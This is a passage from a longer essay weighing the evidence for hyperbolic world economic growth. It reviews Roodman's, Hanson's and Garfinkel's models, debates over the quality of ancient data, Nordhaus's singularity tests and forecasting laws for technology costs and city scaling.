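World output can keep accelerating after population growth slows, because a richer world can fund more research without more people. The usual measure of output is gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman models GWP since 10,000 BC as a single hyperbola disturbed by chance events. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead models it as a short series of exponentials. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show that growth has long been hyperbolic, and he leans towards a single transition around the Industrial Revolution.

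### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman circulated his model in 2020, and Roodman posted the paper again in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. He adds two terms to the growth equation:

dA = (sA^r + δA)dt + σ√(A × A^r) dW

Here A is GWP. sA^r is the feedback in which the world reinvests part of its output in people, machines and knowledge. δA covers steady losses, such as skills that die out, so δ is usually negative. In the last term, dW is a random step up or down at every moment, and σ sets the size of the steps.

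Because growth depends on current output, a plague that halves output also slows later growth, while an early invention speeds it up. Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. Output became infinite by 3000 BC in one of them, but still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

He chose this form of randomness because it gives an exact formula for the probability of every later level of output. That lets him use a record whose data points are 5,000 years apart at the start and nine years apart at the end. But r controls both the trend and the size of the shocks, so the fit may misjudge how random history has been.

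Between 10,000 BC and 2019, gross world product rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, which is 15.5 doublings. The best fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so r is 1.55 and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Adding three rough estimates that go back to a million BC moves the median to 2041. If the series also includes every year since 1950 instead of one in ten, the median is 2060.

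Under the fitted model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. But Roodman acknowledges that this figure and the range around 2047 both depend on the equation being right.

By the formula for the time left, a hyperbola with r = 1.55 that ends in 2047 has to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Using that rate in the formula moves the critical time to about 2069. The model's forecast depends on the level of output and takes no separate account of recent growth, so two slow decades hardly delay the date.

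### Too slow for the 19th century, too fast since 1990

Roodman also ran an out-of-sample test. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, which was at the 95th percentile. He did this for 14 dates in all between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the growth before 1820. Output was at a low percentile for four of the dates since 1990.

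If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no connection between one and the next. Three results in a row above 90 would then occur only about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from earlier history.

This test is more demanding than comparing the whole record with histories simulated from 10,000 BC, where actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The simulated histories take off thousands of years apart, so actual GWP can stay near the middle of them even if it departs from its own earlier pattern for a century or two.

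Roodman compared his model with one in which growth has no tendency to accelerate, and clearly rejected the alternative. But he didn't fit a model with one or two breaks.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's model has such breaks, although they are gradual. He fitted world output since two million BC with a sum of four exponentials, which he calls growth modes. These figures are from the May 2000 version of his paper:

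| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of output from | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Each mode ended when a faster one outgrew it, as in the earlier example of 99 slow units and one fast one. One of Roodman's objections to the sum is that, taken literally, it implies that the beginnings of industry already existed two million years ago. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

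Hanson also looked for a fast-growing part of the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence that science drives the industrial mode, because other measures of science grow faster or more slowly.

Hanson's four exponentials have an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But they have eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. The improvement would easily outweigh the penalty for the extra parameters if the 54 data points were independent, but they aren't, because output drifts above or below his curve for 500 to 1,500 years at a time and some of the modern values are interpolations.

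The mode with the 58-year doubling time has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thinks the fit needs it because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a sum of farming and industry allows. With only three exponentials, the sum fitted visibly worse. He therefore prefers a model with three modes, which combines the old economy x with the new mode y like this:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The transition is sharper when a is larger and slower when a is close to 0. The fitted value is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it is 0.094, which Hanson attributes to better farming freeing workers for industry and industrial technology improving farming. In this version, industry alone doubles every 6.3 years but doesn't overtake the older economy until 2020.

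The published parameters imply these annual growth rates:

| Year | Hyperbola ending in 2047 | Sum of four exponentials | Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.33% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 1700 | 0.52% | 0.55% | 0.47% |
| 1820 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1900 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1950 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 2019 | 6.5% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Eventual limit | none | 4.6% | 11% |

Hanson's curves accelerate smoothly from 1500 to 1950, so the "jump" of the Industrial Revolution lasts centuries in them. They differ from the hyperbola mainly in how much of the acceleration came before 1950 and how much is still to come.

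Growth since 2000 provides a rough test of the curves. Hanson took most of his data from the economist Brad De Long, who added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, so Hanson's curves should be compared with growth of roughly 4.4% a year since 2000 instead of 3.7%. The sum of four exponentials comes close to that rate, his preferred version grows too fast, and the hyperbola grows much too fast.

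Hanson used the past modes to predict the next one. If it sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, output would double every one to three weeks in his preferred version. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson gives a doubling time measured in days and describes the evidence as weak. The timing of the next mode is at least as uncertain, because if the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1996 or 1976, before he wrote the paper.

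### Where the ancient figures come from

Ancient GWP is calculated by multiplying an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person, and both are very uncertain. Roodman (2020) admits that calling the resulting figures "observed" is not strictly accurate.

For population between 10,000 BC and 1900, Kremer and Roodman both rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000–400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier, almost certainly this atlas. McEvedy and Jones jokingly acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

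Other sources rarely disagree with these estimates by more than 30%, but this isn't strong support because the compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. HYDE, a database built for climate research, gives an uncertainty of ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700, without stating how likely the true value is to fall within those ranges.

The only population figures for dates before farming are a few guesses. Kremer and Roodman use three from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. The one for 300,000 BC assumes 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, or about a million people. Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer ones, but these also have problems.

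The first is a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago. Roodman points out that this counts the breeding population that modern humans descend from, and other people may have been alive at the time. The second, half a million people, comes from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that multiplying Weiss's density by his land area gives 9.65 million. When Roodman contacted him, Weiss assumed that the article contained an error.

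These guesses largely determine Hanson's hunting mode. Growth from 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time he reports. If the population had reached 9.65 million in between, it would then have fallen by more than half, and a steady exponential would no longer describe the period.

Estimates of income are no better. The economist Angus Maddison put average income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. De Long had earlier estimated $404, $494 and $512 for the same years by extrapolating from the relation between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Income therefore fell over the first millennium in Maddison's series but rose in De Long's.

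Roodman starts from an income of $400 per person a year in 10,000 BC, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For years between Maddison's estimates, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. This makes it fall between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death. Between 10,000 BC and the year 1, income per person rises by only 17%, while population rises more than fortyfold. Roodman's premodern GWP series is therefore mostly McEvedy and Jones's population series converted to dollars, and it adds little to Kremer's evidence.

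*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* gives an r of 1.5 for the years 1 to 1973, close to Roodman's 1.55. In its model, population and the surplus each person produces both grow hyperbolically, so their product rises with the square of population. The same caution applies to this apparent confirmation, because the model also depends on figures for premodern income and population.

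### Did growth accelerate before 1750?

Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, which means r = 2. He fitted the growth equation to population data from 10,000 BC onwards, adding later data points one by one. The estimate of r wasn't significantly above 1 until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly 0.8 to 1.5. If the data are right, this rules out r = 2, but not exponential growth (r = 1) or a hyperbola almost as strong as Roodman's.

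The result depends on how much weight the longest periods get. When Garfinkel weighted each growth rate by the number of years it covered, r was significantly above 1 for most of the record. But this was mainly due to one data point, the growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming first spread. Without it, the acceleration before the Industrial Revolution was again not significant.

A single wrong estimate can also create or remove an apparent acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population growth rose from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.062% between then and 1500. This increase depends on his estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If there were actually 255 million, an error well within HYDE's range, growth would have slowed from 0.042% to 0.035%.

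Roodman's check for errors in the data doesn't cover this case. He lowered all the ancient values together, by a factor of 2.7 at the earliest dates and less at later ones, and then raised them in the same way. The estimate of r only moved between 1.49 and 1.62, and the median year between 2050 and 2043. The estimate changed so little because r mostly reflects the contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth. Garfinkel points out that a one-off transition would also produce that contrast.

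### Evidence from charcoal and genes

Researchers can estimate ancient populations from archaeological finds rather than guess, because larger populations light more fires and leave more remains. They count the radiocarbon-dated deposits, such as charcoal and bones, from each period in a region, and correct for the fact that older deposits have had longer to disappear.

The published population curves that Garfinkel looked at mostly show a short, steep rise, often followed by a plateau or decline. The researchers who published them often link the rise to the start of intensive farming in the region. Average growth over the few thousand years around such a rise was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This doesn't fit a steady acceleration very well.

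But the number of deposits per person may not be constant. People who settle down to farm build different houses, burn different amounts of wood and bury their dead differently, so deposits could grow faster than the population just when farming begins. Researchers may also be dating the start of intensive farming by the upturn in the curve rather than from independent evidence. Garfinkel relied on the published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

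Genetic data are probably worse, because they give the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises. A comment on Garfinkel's post gives the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out another tribe and takes its land. The total population grows, but much of the genetic diversity disappears. Garfinkel accepted that these data probably can't show how fast the total population grew.

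### Does rejecting r = 2 settle anything?

In a comment on the same post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel agreed that B above 0 is the more important hypothesis. He had focused partly on B = 1 because the radiocarbon curves are too rough to distinguish a hyperbola with a smaller B from an exponential.

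Roodman is right about the mathematics, but if a mild hyperbola fits the premodern data as well as an exponential does, those data can't be evidence for a singularity either.

Roodman also points out that Garfinkel doesn't specify how random shocks affect growth, so it is unclear what would count as a bad fit. Garfinkel accepts this too, but doubts that better statistics can make up for such poor data. Their views of history differ less than their models do, since Roodman thinks growth may well have accelerated in episodes, as his own test indicates.

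### More parameters, or a simpler story?

The longest reply appears to be by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, since Garfinkel answers it with "Hi Paul" and thanks Christiano in the post for commenting on an earlier version. Christiano agrees that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He argues that we should therefore return to whichever model was more plausible before we looked at them, which he thinks is continuous acceleration with random shocks.

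One of his reasons is that three exponentials need about twice as many parameters as Roodman's model, so they should fit much better before anyone prefers them. The idea of separate agricultural and industrial revolutions also comes from the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts in the population data.

Christiano also says that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. Hanson's results support this, since he had to add a fourth exponential to his plain sum of exponentials and an extra parameter for each transition in his preferred version. But this only counts against abrupt transitions. Garfinkel replies that an economy passing from one kind of growth to another over a few centuries needn't look like the sum of two exponentials.

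Garfinkel's main reasons for favouring a transition come from history rather than growth data. Premodern economies got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. This limited how much energy each person could use until fossil fuels became a major source. The key inventions also came disproportionately from Britain. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people, but it made little technological progress in the same period. If population size were the main cause, the inventions would have been more likely to come from China.

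Institutions can hold back growth too. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, and differences in population can't explain the gap. Before the Industrial Revolution, similar barriers could have slowed every country at once.

Christiano isn't convinced, because if many separate changes were necessary, they would tend to arrive at different times and produce gradual acceleration, unless something made them coincide. He treats Britain's lead over China as noise, since a few centuries is only about one doubling when output takes centuries to double. He thinks China might have industrialised a few centuries later anyway. Garfinkel cites historians who doubt that it would have. They attribute China's growth in that period largely to new land and American crops such as maize and potatoes, and see few signs of faster innovation.

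The economic historian Anton Howes adds in another comment that a breakthrough affects total output only in proportion to the size of its industry. A huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. World totals can therefore rise smoothly while individual industries change abruptly, so a smooth curve is weak evidence against jumps.

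### What remains without the data before 1500

Suppose we throw out every estimate from before 1500. By years, this discards 96% of Roodman's record since 10,000 BC, but it leaves more than half of the doublings, 8.2 out of 15.5. With about 430 million people and Maddison's $566 per person, world output in 1500 was roughly $240 billion. Roodman's later figures then give these averages:

| Period | Doublings | Growth per year | Time per doubling |
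|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1820 | 1.6 | 0.35% | 200 years |
| 1820 to 2000 | 5.6 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 1.0 | 3.7% | 19 years |

The claim that growth accelerated enormously remains the best supported. The early figures would have to be very wrong to overturn it, although Garfinkel warns that population estimates up to 1800 are still guesses for most of the world.

We also know, without relying on ancient estimates, that growth was slower at some earlier time. If output had always grown by 0.35% a year before 1500, the whole world would have produced only $400 a year, enough for one person, in about 4300 BC. Christiano uses a similar calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* bases an "ignorance" argument on this slower growth. It argues that growth has clearly sped up over history, so it could do so again, even if nobody trusts a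 specific model of why. The argument works equally well whether growth accelerated once or many times.

World output is no longer growing hyperbolically. The hyperbola that passes through output in 1500, 1820 and 2000 has an r of about 1.9 and becomes infinite around 2005, close to Hanson's 2004, but actual output had only doubled by 2019. Roodman's milder curve doesn't become infinite until 2047, partly because it grows too slowly in the 19th century. Garfinkel thinks the growth rate most likely stabilised around the middle of the 20th century. Output doubled about seven times between 1500 and 2000, so any hyperbolic pattern in the better data lasted for fewer than seven doublings.

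Hanson's regularities also fail. His claim that each new mode grows about a hundred times faster than the last depends on the hunting and farming modes, as does any estimate of how many doublings a mode lasts. Without those modes, only one transition remains, and it took centuries.

It is therefore unclear whether world output accelerated continuously from 1500 to about 1950 or went through a single long transition. The exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world, which could happen only once, may have caused much of the early population growth. A feedback between people and ideas could also have caused it.

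If growth tends to accelerate once every few doublings of output, as the continuous account holds, then several doublings without acceleration since 1950 are strong evidence against that pattern. But if accelerations are rare jumps that happen once in thousands of years, we learn very little from 70 years without one. Garfinkel would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50% if he were sure that there had been two, but the data since 1500 contain at most one.

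## Have modern economies and technologies kept accelerating?

World totals combine rich countries with poor ones that are catching up, so they can hide what happens to growth in the richest economies. The United States has one of the best long records of income per person. It has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870, with interruptions such as the Great Depression. At that rate, income per person has doubled a little over four times, about once every 35 years. If each doubling had taken 68% as long as the one before, as in Roodman's fit to gross world product, the fourth would have taken only 11 years.

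### More researchers, but no faster growth

The economist Charles Jones built an argument on this steadiness in two 1995 papers, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* and *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Leading models at the time assumed that each researcher raises productivity by a fixed percentage a year, much as each person does in Kremer's model:

growth rate of A = δR

Here A is productivity, R is the number of researchers and δ measures how much each one contributes. If R doubles, productivity growth should double. But the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose roughly fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and productivity growth didn't rise.

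Jones therefore changed how much researchers benefit from earlier discoveries:

dA/dt = δRA^φ

If φ is 1, this is the old model. If φ is below 1, the same percentage growth in A takes more researchers as A rises. Steady income growth then depends on a growing research workforce, and it would slow if the workforce stopped growing.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives two reasons why growth economists haven't taken unbounded growth seriously: productivity growth hasn't accelerated, and the models that predict unbounded growth leave out diminishing returns to research.

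Jones's evidence doesn't rule out a feedback loop, though. If AI allowed higher output to produce more researchers again, as it did before the demographic transition, growth could accelerate even with φ below 1, provided R rose fast enough.

### Does productivity grow in a straight line?

Income can grow steadily while productivity growth slows, for example because workers get more education. Economists usually measure productivity by total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. In Nordhaus's chart of US data by decade, TFP growth rises from the late 19th century, peaks in the 1950s and falls to 1.0% a year for 2000 to 2014.

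The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity normally grows by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage, so r is 0 in the growth equation. If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. Its growth rate therefore fell from 2.5% at first to 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and to 1% after 60 years. The second doubling would take 80 years.

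Income per person grows faster than this because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, income per person is proportional to productivity to the power 1.5. The yearly gains in income then keep growing, but the percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

According to NYU Stern, the straight line beats an exponential in every country for which Philippon had data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for it in the United States, even when their analysis starts by giving the straight line low odds. (This Jones is Callum Jones, not Charles.)

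US productivity doubled only about 1.3 times between 1947 and 2007. As with the growth of a single bacterium, that is hardly enough to tell a straight line from an exponential. Philippon's line also has breaks in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, where the yearly gain changes. Breaks like these could still trace a hyperbola, but only if they came at shorter and shorter intervals. The three breaks came a little over a century apart, and there has been no other in the nearly hundred years since the last.

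### When growth began in England

English records go back further. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. As in Kremer's model, more workers on the same land means lower wages, unless productivity rises:

wage = cA / L^s

L is the number of workers, c is a constant, and s determines how strongly crowding lowers wages.

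Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population started to rise together, which can only happen in this equation if productivity, A, rises.

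Bouscasse and colleagues estimated s from what happened to wages after the Black Death, and got similar results from a full model of how population responds to wages. Productivity didn't grow before 1600. It then grew by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

These estimates suggest that growth accelerated in steps. It became 2.5 times as fast after 1800, though average productivity was only about 40% higher than in the previous two centuries. A hyperbola would need an r of nearly 4 to match that. But English productivity also depended on ideas and trade from abroad, so England alone can't show whether the world followed a smoother curve.

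The estimates are also uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues can't rule out the tiny but positive growth before 1500 that Kremer's population figures imply. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's rival series, English productivity is no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. The size of the second step, the jump in productivity growth around 1810, depends on how they treat land. Steam power made production less dependent on land, which explains much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution. Without an allowance for this, the jump would be much larger.

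### Can computers speed up the whole economy?

Even if growth has been steady so far, computers could make it accelerate. In a paper whose final version was published in 2021, Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in data up to about 2015. He defines the "singularity" as the time when economic growth exceeds 20% a year, rather than a date at which a curve becomes infinite.

The cost of computing has fallen enormously, but most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. The economic effect depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25 and the price of information halves relative to other inputs, firms use about 2.4 times as much information relative to the others, and relative spending on it rises by 19%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as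 much, and relative spending falls by 29%.

With an elasticity below 1, the share of information in the economy shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth ends up depending on the inputs that improve slowly. With an elasticity above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) gradually takes over. Output then becomes proportional to the amount of this capital times its quality. Suppose its quality improves at a constant rate h. The growth rate of output tends towards

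h + be^(ht)

where b is a constant that depends on how much the economy saves. Part of this growth rate is itself an exponential, so output follows a double exponential and never becomes infinite. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. A hyperbola would require h itself to rise as the economy grows.

Consumers can shift their spending towards information too, but this can't cause unlimited growth, because total consumption can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part. The shift also doesn't seem to be happening. Among 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices had a slightly shrinking share of spending, which slowed total growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year.

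For production, Nordhaus ran six tests on US data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
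| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | No broad speed-up in industries outside information technology | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

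The negative results are good evidence that growth wasn't accelerating at the time, but the projected dates are much less reliable. They come from extending slow trends in a straight line, whereas in theory the change should speed up. Totals for a whole economy also show acceleration late if only a small part of it grows fast, as in the earlier example of 99 slow units and one fast one. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* adds that Nordhaus's model is one of many possible models. Growth in his model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, so we can learn little from the tests about AI that speeds up innovation.

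### A rerun in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. In the 1 July 2026 update, two indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

The neutral group includes the growth of output, labour productivity and TFP, which are the most direct measures of whether the economy is accelerating. The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, were neutral in an earlier edition and are now mild.

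The Lab calls a result mild if it is above the 80th percentile of what chance variation would produce, and strong if it reaches the 95th. Six of the 12 indicators passed the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But several indicators overlap, and the Lab compares recent values with the level of each trend in 2010. An indicator that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence. The Lab describes both strong results as continuing upward trends, so they don't show a new acceleration.

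The Lab also dropped one of the tests that Nordhaus's data had failed. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output near a singularity. The Lab thinks output could instead grow faster than capital, because each machine would eventually produce more and more.

### Information technology since the 19th century

Information technology is a more promising place to look for acceleration because its records cover far more doublings. Nordhaus estimates that computing has become "millions of billions times faster and cheaper" than the best human calculators of the 19th century. That gain is about 50 doublings, compared with 15.5 for world output since 10,000 BC.

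Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth in information technology was exponential. They used six series: how much data fits into a given volume, how fast a cable carries data, how fast a machine calculates, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six go back to the 19th century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, and the noise model allows errors to carry over from one record to the next.

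The fitted curve is exponential if a parameter λ is zero and hyperbolic if it is negative. In the growth equation, r equals 1 - λ. λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so a single exponential doesn't fit any of them. But the standard errors of the critical times are too large to give meaningful dates.

Growth can accelerate dramatically even when r is slightly above 1. If the doubling time fell from 20 years to one year over 50 doublings, r would be only about 1.09. The critical time would still be just 17 years away, because growth would already be so fast. A slight slowdown could remove the singularity altogether.

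Nagy and colleagues also fitted an exponential with one break. It had a better BIC score, which includes a penalty for its extra parameter, than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to choose between the two models. Nordhaus had earlier found a major break in the growth of computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A single change like this could explain much of the apparent acceleration.

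The remaining candidate was Ray Kurzweil's double exponential. Kurzweil argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so that the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

growth rate of A = ae^(θt)

The growth rate of a double exponential doubles at fixed intervals of time, while that of a hyperbola doubles at ever shorter intervals. The double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbola in four series and a better one in two, again by small margins. All these scores measure fit to past data, which Nagy and colleagues call an unreliable basis for forecasting.

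Recent supercomputer speeds don't support further acceleration. Nordhaus reports that the fastest supercomputer performed 93 × 10^15 operations a second in 2016, and that speeds had been growing by 82% a year. At that rate, a machine would have reached 10^18 in 2020. Frontier was the first on the official ranking to do so, in 2022, so growth had slowed to about 50% a year. Both the hyperbola and Kurzweil's curve require growth to speed up, though the fastest machine is only one measure of computing.

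Kurzweil's forecasts for the economy have done no better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US output has grown at its trend rate with no obvious acceleration. The exceptions were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, after the pandemic recession. In 2024, Kurzweil acknowledged the problem, calling it a "productivity puzzle".

### Which curves forecast best?

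Hindcasting is an out-of-sample test in which the analyst forecasts known data from earlier data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The best-known laws in the test were

- Moore's law: cost = Be^(-mt)
- Wright's law: cost = Bx^(-w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, perhaps because people learn by doing.

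Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, and the difference was on the borderline of statistical significance. With a typical law, a forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of almost 3 after 20 years. Accuracy varied much less from law to law. Even a law with the smallest errors in every respect would be off by a factor of 2.6 after 20 years, compared with 3.7 for a law with the largest.

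Nagy and colleagues left a law that combined time and total production out of their final comparison because it forecast poorly, even though it fitted the past well. Other flexible curves, including hyperbolas with a free r and t*, could have the same problem.

The result shows that assuming a constant rate of improvement gives useful forecasts, but not that it gives better forecasts than assuming an accelerating rate, because the comparison included no hyperbola or double exponential. The series were also only 10 to 39 years long, so a slow acceleration would be hard to see.

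The same limitation applies to *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with a trend, in which each year's surprise permanently changes the level. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

Forecast errors come partly from new surprises and partly from errors in the estimated trend. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. When Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts for dozens of technologies, the errors followed a common pattern close to their theory. Analysts can therefore use a random walk with a constant trend as a baseline, which an accelerating curve has to beat at forecasting.

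Wright's law also shows how a technology could accelerate. Lower costs increase demand, which raises production and lowers costs further. If a 1% fall in cost increases yearly sales by e%, then

dx/dt = kx^(we)

This is the growth equation with r = we. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, w is about 0.32, so growth would be hyperbolic only if e exceeded 3.1. Total production of most of the 62 technologies grew roughly exponentially. In that case Moore's law and Wright's law give the same curve, which is why they performed almost equally well. There is no sign that this loop was strong enough to make production grow hyperbolically.

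### Do cities speed up innovation?

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that output, wages and patents rise faster than population, roughly as N^β, where N is population and β is between 1.1 and 1.3. With β = 1.15, a city twice as large produces 11% more per person, presumably because its people meet and exchange ideas more often.

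They then assumed that a city uses its output to maintain its population and to add to it:

dN/dt = aN^β - bN

The first term is the growth that output makes possible, and the second is the growth lost to upkeep. Once a city is large enough, the first term dominates and the equation becomes the growth equation with r = β. That equation has a singularity, but a city would run out of resources before reaching it. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city avoids collapse through a major innovation, which changes a and b and postpones the singularity. But the city is larger after each innovation, so the next one has to come sooner.

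With β = 1.15 and one innovation per doubling, each interval between innovations is about 90% as long as the last, so all the intervals together add up to only about ten times the first. Resetting the clock therefore still leaves a final date unless the required intervals eventually stop shrinking.

The evidence for the exponent is disputed. Cosma Shalizi's *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) reanalysed US cities and found that output per person could equally well rise with the logarithm of population. Total output would then rise as N log N, and growth that followed this rule would be double exponential, with no singularity. Shalizi also found that size explains little of the difference between cities, and that large cities are more productive mainly because they have more specialised, high-value service industries. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues found in *Constructing Cities,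 Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015) that exponents for England and Wales can change considerably with the choice of city boundaries.

A more basic objection is that the exponent comes from comparing different cities at one time, so it doesn't show what happens to one city as it grows. Large cities may attract skilled people and profitable firms from smaller ones, which raises their output without making the country more productive. The equation also assumes that a city turns extra output into extra people. But cities mostly grow through migration, and since the demographic transition, higher incomes have come with fewer births.

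### How S-curves add up

Similar resets occur in technology. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes how each technology, such as one type of transistor, follows an S-curve, while computing as a whole keeps improving because new technologies replace old ones. If each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every ten years, performance rises tenfold per decade, which is roughly exponential growth.

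For a hyperbola, each new technology has to arrive sooner. If each one improves performance by a factor M, its S-curve must take M^(-(r-1)) times as long as the last one. With M = 10 and r = 1.3, that is half as long:

| Technology | Performance reached | Year, if exponential | Year, if hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 18.75 |
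| All later ones | no limit | never ends | before year 20 |

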